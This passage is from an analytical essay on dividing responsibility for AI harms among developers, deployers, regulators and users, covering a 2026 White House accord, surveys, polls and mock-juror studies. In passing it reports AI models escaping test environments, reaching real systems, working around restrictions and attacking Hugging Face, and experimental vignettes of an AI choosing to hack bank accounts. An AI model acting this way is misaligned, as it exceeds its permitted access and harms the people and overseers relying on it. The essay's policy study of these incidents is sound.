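Five days later, on 29 September, the companies did get a different kind of government agreement. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with the term Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign. According to Fladgate, the meeting followed OpenAI's decision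 to cancel the release of its latest model over safety concerns.

Infosecurity Magazine sets out the accord's four layers. A company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and making sure that models don't hack into other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
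3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the controls as well
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal requirements but leaves open turning its steps into law later. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

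The September text had no dates. On 3 December the signatories agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force, whose chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists these dates.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
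| End of January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into effect, and try to have an independent committee of its board meet to check compliance |

The deadlines are in a slightly odd order, since each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have any minimum standards, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The standards are also "internal", though minimum safety standards normally come from someone other than the company that must meet them. The six companies may therefore set six different minimums, and each auditor may end up checking its client against a standard the client wrote.

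Even so, the dates are useful because on 1 January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, whereas in September nobody could have shown that a signatory had broken its word.

### Shared duties or parallel ones?

The accord's subtitle calls it a "joint commitment", but if one signatory fails, the others owe nothing extra. If Meta's auditor finds that Meta's controls don't work, Meta's board committee should see that the company fixes them. Google, Nvidia and the other signatories don't have to help with the repairs, cover the cost or compensate anyone whom a Meta model harms. By contrast, an American nuclear operator could be billed up to $165.9 million per reactor when another operator fails.

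Six companies have made the same promise, and each answers only for its own models. The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that the accord's text stresses each company's own responsibility to build public trust. The signatories' only joint duty is to meet and work on standards.

Parallel duties are often the right kind. In the Hugging Face case and the October disclosures, one company controlled both the model and the setting and could most easily have prevented the harm. If OpenAI had tested its controls properly in June, nobody else would have needed to act. Making Google partly responsible for OpenAI's tests would have added cost and perhaps confusion.

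The industry's shared commitments work less well when the controls are split between organizations. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe four earlier incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during security exercises that an outside partner had built. The models were told they had no internet access, but the partner's environment allowed it. Under the accord, Anthropic would have to check its own controls, but neither the partner nor AISI has signed anything. Someone needs to be responsible for confirming that the environment matches its description in the instructions, and a contract between developer and partner could assign that job more precisely than the accord does.

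According to Fladgate, Musk has suggested that rival developers test one another's models before release. This would be a shared duty because each company would do safety work on products it doesn't own and share the embarrassment if it missed a problem.

The accord doesn't cover deployers. The triage vendor and the hospital don't train frontier models, so they neither make commitments under it nor receive any. The only recent industry text that links developers and deployers is the British Dumfries House Principles for AI. King Charles presented them on 4 December at a reception attended by executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes the principles: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms."

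The sentence is easy to agree with because it doesn't say what the responsibility should be proportionate to. In the hypothetical £100 million fund, the deployers would owe £10 million if their share were based on risk or ability to pay, and £40 million if it were based on benefit. The backers of the principles don't intend them to shape future regulation, so nobody may ever have to choose between these measures.

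### Promises without penalties

The most common complaint about the accord is that nothing happens to a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP he was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing when hacking incidents were already happening. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, had made the same point about Hassabis's plan in July, saying that international standards bodies in finance worked because breaking their rules had real consequences.

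Defenders have several replies. Zuckerberg argues that developers already have strong reasons of their own to move at a safe pace. OpenAI's cancelled release lends this some support, but OpenAI had the same reasons in May, when its staff saw the early warnings, and it still didn't act effectively. Shri Narayanan, a colleague of Jia's, sees the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered.

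The external auditor is the strongest part of the accord, and its value will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis of the FINRA-style plans from July, compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 crisis. It proposes that industry pay for testing tools that every evaluator could use, and that the work of defining "safe" be funded entirely from other sources. This division is sensible because a company's money can do little harm when it buys computers, but rather more when it pays the people who set the pass mark.

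An auditor also needs access to the developer's models. According to the Council, outside evaluators currently see a model only if its developer agrees, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. An honest auditor hired on those terms could still miss an internal research model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, because nobody had shown it to them.

### The risk of looking like a cartel

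Competition law may explain why the accord has each company take on the same duties separately. Six companies that each promise to hire an auditor agree on little that affects customers, while an agreement to delay releases would be much riskier legally.

A French-language report by Le360 (2026) says that even a purely private standards body would need a law behind it, partly to protect its members from a charge of collusion. FINRA has a statute and the SEC behind it, but the Standards Authority has neither so far.

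Amodei asked in September for a narrow exemption from competition law so that the leading developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that want exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". Ferguson is now a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines. David Sacks argued that any company worried about the pace of AI should slow down on its own.

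Sacks's answer avoids the legal problem, but a developer that slows down alone loses customers to rivals that don't, which is the prisoner's dilemma in Laufer and colleagues' model. Le360 calls a unilateral slowdown improbable because investors have put so much money into these companies. An exemption limited to safety tests and incident reports, with an official present when the companies meet, would address much of Ferguson's concern. An exemption that let the companies agree on release dates would be harder to defend.

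### Who writes the rules

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes a blog post in which Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails and says the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Gomez added on television that a small group of companies shouldn't define the rules for everyone.

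Some evidence supports Gomez. According to reports collected in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg proposed the accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it. In August the administration had agreed with the largest developers on a voluntary framework for testing new models. It kept the contents private, so companies without access couldn't prepare for the tests. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy with the arrangement.

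Supporters of these schemes can point to the exemptions. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier and give open-source developers seats on the board. The Standards Authority doesn't plan to start with Meta or most open-source projects. These plans address the worry that rules will crush small firms, at least for now, but they don't satisfy Gomez, who wants a say in the rules as well as relief from them. A company that is exempt this year may cross the threshold next year and have to pass a test written by its competitors.

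The incumbents have one good argument, which is that they know the most about frontier models and had the accidents themselves. Rules drafted without them would probably miss things their engineers learned in July. That is a reason to take their evidence and money, but a weaker reason to give them a majority of the votes. According to TechCentral, Hassabis himself wanted a board with a majority of independent members.

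### The companies that use AI

Large deployers have started to organise too. In the summer Jamie Dimon, head of JPMorgan Chase, began expanding the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure and approached more than 40 companies in banking, energy, water, transport and other industries. CNA's *Exclusive-JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks* describes the alliance's aims as sharing information about AI risks and working with the government on safeguards.

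On 19 November, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council, which is more openly political. In an open letter, they say that corporate America has been left out of the conversation about AI policy. *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026) reports two practical complaints from John Bailey, an adviser to the council.

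Developers have to report certain incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses have to manage the risk at their end. The EU's high-risk rules require a hospital to report serious incidents to its vendor, and Bailey wants vendors to pass information to their customers as well. If a developer learned that its model sometimes works around restrictions, a hospital that had connected the model to its patient records would want to know that day.

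This seems the easiest demand to meet. A developer that has already written a report for a regulator can send a version to its customers with little extra work, though it may have to hold back details that would help attackers until it has fixed the weakness. The government's Gold Eagle initiative, launched in July, is already a partial model. Through it, developers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies share the software vulnerabilities that AI discovers.

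Bailey also complains about sudden shutdowns. If a developer or the government switches off a model after a safety incident, this disrupts every company that has built the model into a critical system. The shutdown can protect the public from one danger but expose it to another, and the developer may not know which of its customers run hospitals. The June export controls caused a smaller disruption of this kind, when Anthropic's customers lost two models overnight and waited about two weeks to get them back.

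The council's members are very large, and a village clinic has no more say in it than in the accord. Deployers could reasonably ask for warning before a shutdown when the danger allows it, but no developer can promise to keep a dangerous model running. Deployers who gained a say would probably have to take on some work too, because only a hospital can make sure that its nurses still know how to sort patients when the triage assistant stops working.

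## Surveys and measurements of who bears risk and who can reduce it

Developers and deployers each save money if the other does more of the safety work, so their proposals are weak evidence of who should do it. Researchers have also asked AI experts, the public and mock jurors, most of whom have less to gain from the answer.

### How 272 experts rated each party

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries who is most exposed to AI risks and who should deal with them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. There were three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

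The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, including discrimination, fraud, unreliable systems and AI-assisted weapons. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the difficulty of explaining how AI systems reach decisions. For each risk they rated, the experts scored seven kinds of party from 1 to 5, once for vulnerability and once for responsibility.

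Vulnerability meant how much a party depends on or deals with AI, and how badly it would suffer if something went wrong. Responsibility had three parts:

- obligation, or how far the party should take the lead in addressing the risk
- capability, or how far it has the skills and resources to do so
- causal influence, or how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

The experts combined capability and obligation into one score, which hides important differences. For example, a university and a vendor could both score 3 for a triage assistant. The university, with its excellent security researchers, may be very capable of finding flaws in the assistant without having caused them. The vendor, which sold the assistant untested, has a strong obligation to fix it but may lack the staff.

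In the triage case, the patient is what the study calls an affected stakeholder, the nurse is a user and the hospital is a deployer. The vendor could count as a deployer, a specialised developer or both. The median ratings formed a fairly clear pattern:

- Developers of general-purpose models scored 4 to 5 for responsibility on nearly all the risks, and typically 3 to 4 for vulnerability.
- Governance bodies, meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies, also scored 4 to 5 for responsibility on most risks.
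- Deployers had moderate to high responsibility for many risks.
- Infrastructure providers, which supply computing power, cloud services or data, were the least vulnerable, with a score of 2 on most risks.
- Users scored 4 to 5 for vulnerability on nearly all the risks, and mostly no more than moderately for responsibility.
- Affected stakeholders were just as vulnerable as users, and scored 2 to 3 for responsibility on most risks.

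The experts agreed most about the extremes. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if, among other things, at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. The test is fairly loose, since a rating of 4 could count as a consensus even if some experts chose 3 and others chose 5.

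The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments added no new safeguards. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the average estimate fell from 21.5% to about 12% for AI with dangerous capabilities, and from 16.6% to about 7% for reckless competition between developers. I wouldn't treat these as reliable forecasts, because subject experts have often given much higher odds of extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters. But the experts did expect precautions to help, which is a reason to decide who must take them.

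### From a rating to a bill

If these responsibility scores were used to divide costs, each group's share would depend on how the researchers had numbered the survey answers. Suppose a £100 million safety fund charged developers and deployers in proportion to their scores, 5 for developers and 3 for deployers. Developers would pay £62.5 million. If the researchers had numbered the same five answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the scores would be 4 and 2, and developers would pay £66.7 million even though respondents' opinions were the same.

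The scores also apply to kinds of party rather than individual companies. There are a few leading developers and a huge number of deployers, so "moderately responsible" could mean a large total burden for deployers but a tiny one for each deployer, such as a clinic.

The panel is also not a random sample of experts. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered, and they may worry about AI risk more than most experts do. Of the 227 experts in the breakdown by employer, 102 worked at universities and only nine at frontier AI companies. A panel with more developers might have placed more responsibility on customers. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but had no influence over the data or analysis. Banks are among the larger deployers of AI, so the bank had some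 interest in the results.

Even a better sample wouldn't settle what is fair, because the definition of responsibility includes obligation and a high score therefore reflects the expert's moral view. Saeri and colleagues recognise that disagreements about vulnerability are largely factual and could shrink with better evidence, while disagreements about responsibility are largely about values.

### Where experts put more on deployers and users

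In written comments, some experts explained why they departed from the general pattern. The researchers chose a few comments on each risk to illustrate different lines of reasoning, so the comments don't show how common each view was.

One expert with experience at a deployer argued that deployers should have the main responsibility for privacy. A deployer decides which supplier to use, what data to send, how long to keep it and what to promise its users. The argument is persuasive in the hospital case. The large AI company can offer a setting that stores no patient records, but only the hospital or its vendor can choose it, and only they know which records they are sending.

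Another expert made a similar argument about security, saying that weaknesses often lie in the whole system, which the deployer assembles, rather than in the model. A third gave deployers the main responsibility for the spread of false information because they choose how to distribute and rank it. A fourth thought the usual answer confused two roles, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are both developers and deployers. A company may be able to limit who uses its chatbot but be unable to train a general-purpose model never to produce misleading text.

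Some experts placed more responsibility on users. One compared AI developers to knife makers, who would have to sell blunt knives if they were held responsible for every stabbing. The comparison works for a person who deliberately asks a chatbot for hate speech, but is much less convincing for a nurse who follows a triage rating in good faith.

The experts also disagreed about infrastructure providers. One argued that these companies decide which models and checking tools customers can get, and at what price, so a high price can keep a small vendor from using a tool for detecting bias. Another couldn't see how to hold providers responsible without letting them inspect their customers' private data. Both points seem right to me, and they support a limited duty, since a cloud company can offer affordable safety tools without reading private data such as medical records.

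The comments suggest that a single ranking of parties is too crude to base rules on. The developer should probably do most of the safety work on a model's dangerous abilities, and the deployer most of the work on how patients' data is handled.

### Why the mismatch weakens incentives

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of its own study, calls the main finding a "responsibility gap". The people most vulnerable to AI risks can do little about them, and the organisations that experts hold most responsible suffer less if they do nothing.

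In Shavell's models, a company that expects to pay for only part of the harm it causes will spend too little on preventing it. Neil Thompson, one of the study's authors, labels the combination of high responsibility and low vulnerability "Underinvestment?" in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for the US standards agency NIST. The study does not show whether anyone underinvests, because it measured opinions about who should act, not how much anyone spends.

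The gap is also narrower for developers than the headline result suggests. They scored 3 to 4 for vulnerability, largely because of lawsuits, damage to their reputations and action by regulators, while infrastructure providers scored 2. Legislators can make developers more vulnerable by strengthening the laws behind lawsuits and regulation. The experts rated vulnerability before the EU could enforce its rules for general-purpose models and before the break-ins of summer 2026, so they might give developers a higher score now.

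Other industries also commonly have a gap between who is most vulnerable to a risk and who is expected to reduce it. Passengers are more vulnerable to a plane crash than the company that built the plane, but few people think passengers should check the plane's safety themselves. Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation and medicine address this gap with compulsory standards, enforcement and liability, while comparable rules for AI were new or missing.

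They worry more that the two most responsible groups, developers and regulators, could fail together. Developers under pressure from rivals may cut back on safety and also lobby for weaker rules, which leaves regulators less able to make up for the cuts. Giving deployers and infrastructure providers some duties would add a layer of protection. But it could create what the study calls an "accountability sink", the same danger that Floridi saw in making everyone responsible.

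### What the public wants

Polls of the general public also put companies first, though they rarely distinguish between the company that builds a model and the one that uses it. After the reports of AI systems escaping from tests, YouGov asked people in Britain who bears the most responsibility for such incidents:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The company that built and deployed the AI system | 56% |
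| The individual researchers or engineers | 14% |
| Government or regulators | 8% |
| The company whose systems were breached | 7% |
| Don't know | 14% |

The first answer suits the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI had both roles, but it doesn't show whom people would choose in the hospital case, where the roles are split. Many people still want government involved, despite its low figure. In the same poll, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes and 61% wanted stricter regulation of testing, while only 24% favoured self-regulation and voluntary codes.

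Americans' answers depend heavily on the wording. *The AI Safety Majority*, a report by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, describes a June 2026 poll that asked US voters to choose between two policies at a time. Voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. But the option without regulation placed all responsibility on users, while the standards were meant to stop AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control. Hardly anyone would want to leave preventing bioweapons to users, so the result is weaker evidence of what voters think about ordinary errors, where a hospital that ignores its software's instructions might deserve some of the responsibility.

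Gallup found a much smaller gap between support for government and industry as rule-makers. It reported that 97% of US adults wanted rules for AI safety and security, while 54% said the government should create them and a similar share thought companies should develop a shared set. The last two figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must have chosen both, which a forced choice would have hidden. Wanting both is reasonable and close to the FINRA model.

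In a Fox News poll, men and voters over 65 preferred that Congress take control of AI development, while women and younger voters preferred that the tech industry monitor its own work. Only 11% wanted the president to regulate AI development.

People can also want the government to act without trusting it to act well. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 US adult citizens in February and March 2026 found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. But Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that in February 2026 Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. Support for a government duty may therefore depend partly on who is in government.

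The clearest evidence on deployers' duties concerns disclosure. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports an August 2026 survey in which 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, and 76% said companies should disclose when it makes decisions about customers. For schools using AI to evaluate students, the figure was 77%. Fewer than 6% disagreed with any of these. Only the deployer can reliably make these disclosures, because the company that trained the model doesn't know which applicants a particular employer is assessing. But disclosure costs little, and the questions didn't cover whether people would accept higher prices to pay for testing.

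### How people divide blame between maker and user

Experiments can isolate differences that a poll question combines. In five studies reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American participants read short stories about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100.

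In the first study, a user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose to do it by hacking. The 50 participants rated how much each had caused the loss, giving the AI an average of 80 and the user 42. In the second study, the user ordered the hacking and received the higher rating, 82 compared with 62 for the AI.

The fourth study added a developer to the story. In one version, the developer had skipped security tests that could have predicted the problem, and the user had left the AI unsupervised. Participants rated the developer at about 82 for causing the loss and the AI at 73. The user scored about 38, compared with 51 in the earlier version without a developer, while the AI's rating hardly changed. Participants therefore seem to hold the user less responsible when the story includes a developer, even though they are free to rate both highly.

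In the other version, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the AI knowing from its own tests that it could attack banks. Respondents blamed the user most but rated the developer highest for foreseeing the harm. People apparently expect developers to know what their products can do, even when someone else misuses them.

The developer was careless or worse in both versions. The study therefore didn't measure how people would judge a developer that ran every sensible test and still caused harm, which is the central case for duties without fault. Adding a version with a careful developer would be easy, and more useful here than another study of careless ones.

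The fifth study split the AI into a language model that planned the attack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool 78 for causing the loss, the language model 69 and the user 25. In a real supply chain, different companies might supply the model and the tool. People might then blame the tool's supplier more only because its product acted last, even if the model's supplier could have prevented the attack more cheaply.

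### When jurors can't blame the machine

Some people blame the AI itself, which can't compensate anyone. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign that blame when the law doesn't let them assign it to the AI. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each two of four cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI. They then had to divide it again without the AI.

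Among the 190 participants in the main analysis, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Three of them began with the same percentages in the manuscript case but moved the AI's 15% in different ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
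| Second answer, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A assigned all of the AI's fault to the company. Juror B raised everyone's share in proportion. Juror C moved the AI's fault to the victim and the user, and also reduced the company's share.

If the loss was $100,000 and the victim's own fault reduced the payment, the victim would receive $90,000 under juror A's answer and $75,000 under juror C's. If each defendant had to pay only its own share, the company would owe $55,000 under juror A's answer and $30,000 under juror C's. Under juror C's answer, joint and several liability would let the victim collect the whole $75,000 from the company if the user couldn't pay. The victim would still receive $15,000 less than under juror A's answer, because juror C assigned the victim more fault.

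Across all four cases, jurors shifted at least some of the AI's fault to the victim or user in 71 of 97 answers (73%). Much of this was proportional scaling like juror B's. On a stricter measure that accounts for scaling, the figure was 26 of 95 (27%). Whether the first figure is a problem depends on whether the company should answer for everything its AI does, a legal and moral question the experiment can't settle. The second is more worrying because those jurors gave the victim or user more fault than their original shares would justify.

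Nguyen and colleagues treat the developer and the deployer as one party because both are likely to be corporations, which can divide liability between themselves by contract. This is reasonable when a large bank buys from a large developer, but the small triage vendor may have to accept whatever its supplier offers. The experiment also had no doctor or nurse between the AI and the victim. I expect some jurors would blame the nurse, as English doctors already fear, but that would need testing.

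An earlier study by Lima and colleagues, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, did distinguish developers from users. Respondents held both responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. Ordinary people can therefore divide payment differently from blame, as also happens in law.

### What each party is able to do

A rule that divides duties by ability needs evidence of what each party can do, and opinion surveys provide only indirect evidence. The Delphi experts gave one score for obligation, capability and influence together, so their scores can't be used to measure capability alone.

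In their comments, several experts thought that unequal access to computing power would keep reinforcing itself, since computing is cheaper to run at a large scale and the companies that build AI are well placed to capture its benefits. On average, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe from concentrated power at 18%, falling only to about 11% with practical precautions. These estimates concern the effects of concentration, not how much computing power a company has available for safety tests.

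For small firms, the main difficulty may be fixed costs. One expert noted that extra computing for checks can make an AI service more accurate and less biased, but also makes it harder to sell at a competitive price. Suppose a proper test of a triage assistant costs €200,000 whoever runs it. That is 5% of annual revenue for a vendor that makes €4 million a year, and 0.001% for a developer that makes €20 billion. The vendor may know more about triage but be less able to pay for the test. Lighter paperwork of the kind the EU allows would not reduce the cost of the test.

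Public documents may also provide evidence. Thompson's slides describe a search of about 13,000 documents from large companies worldwide, including annual reports, AI policies and web pages, to see which risks each company addresses. Such a search could reveal risks that a whole industry ignores. But companies may not follow their own policies, however good, and some with strong safety teams may publish little. A hospital choosing a triage assistant also needs more specific information, such as how often the underlying model misreads women's symptoms and whether the latest update changed that.

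The evidence is thinnest for poorer countries. One expert expected AI that works better for some groups than others to disproportionately harm speakers of languages with little training data and countries with limited digital infrastructure. Such countries may also find it harder to test a model before hospitals use it or to investigate after it fails. Two of the 211 experts in the regional breakdown were from Africa and three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, so the panel is a poor guide to what regulators and hospitals there can do.
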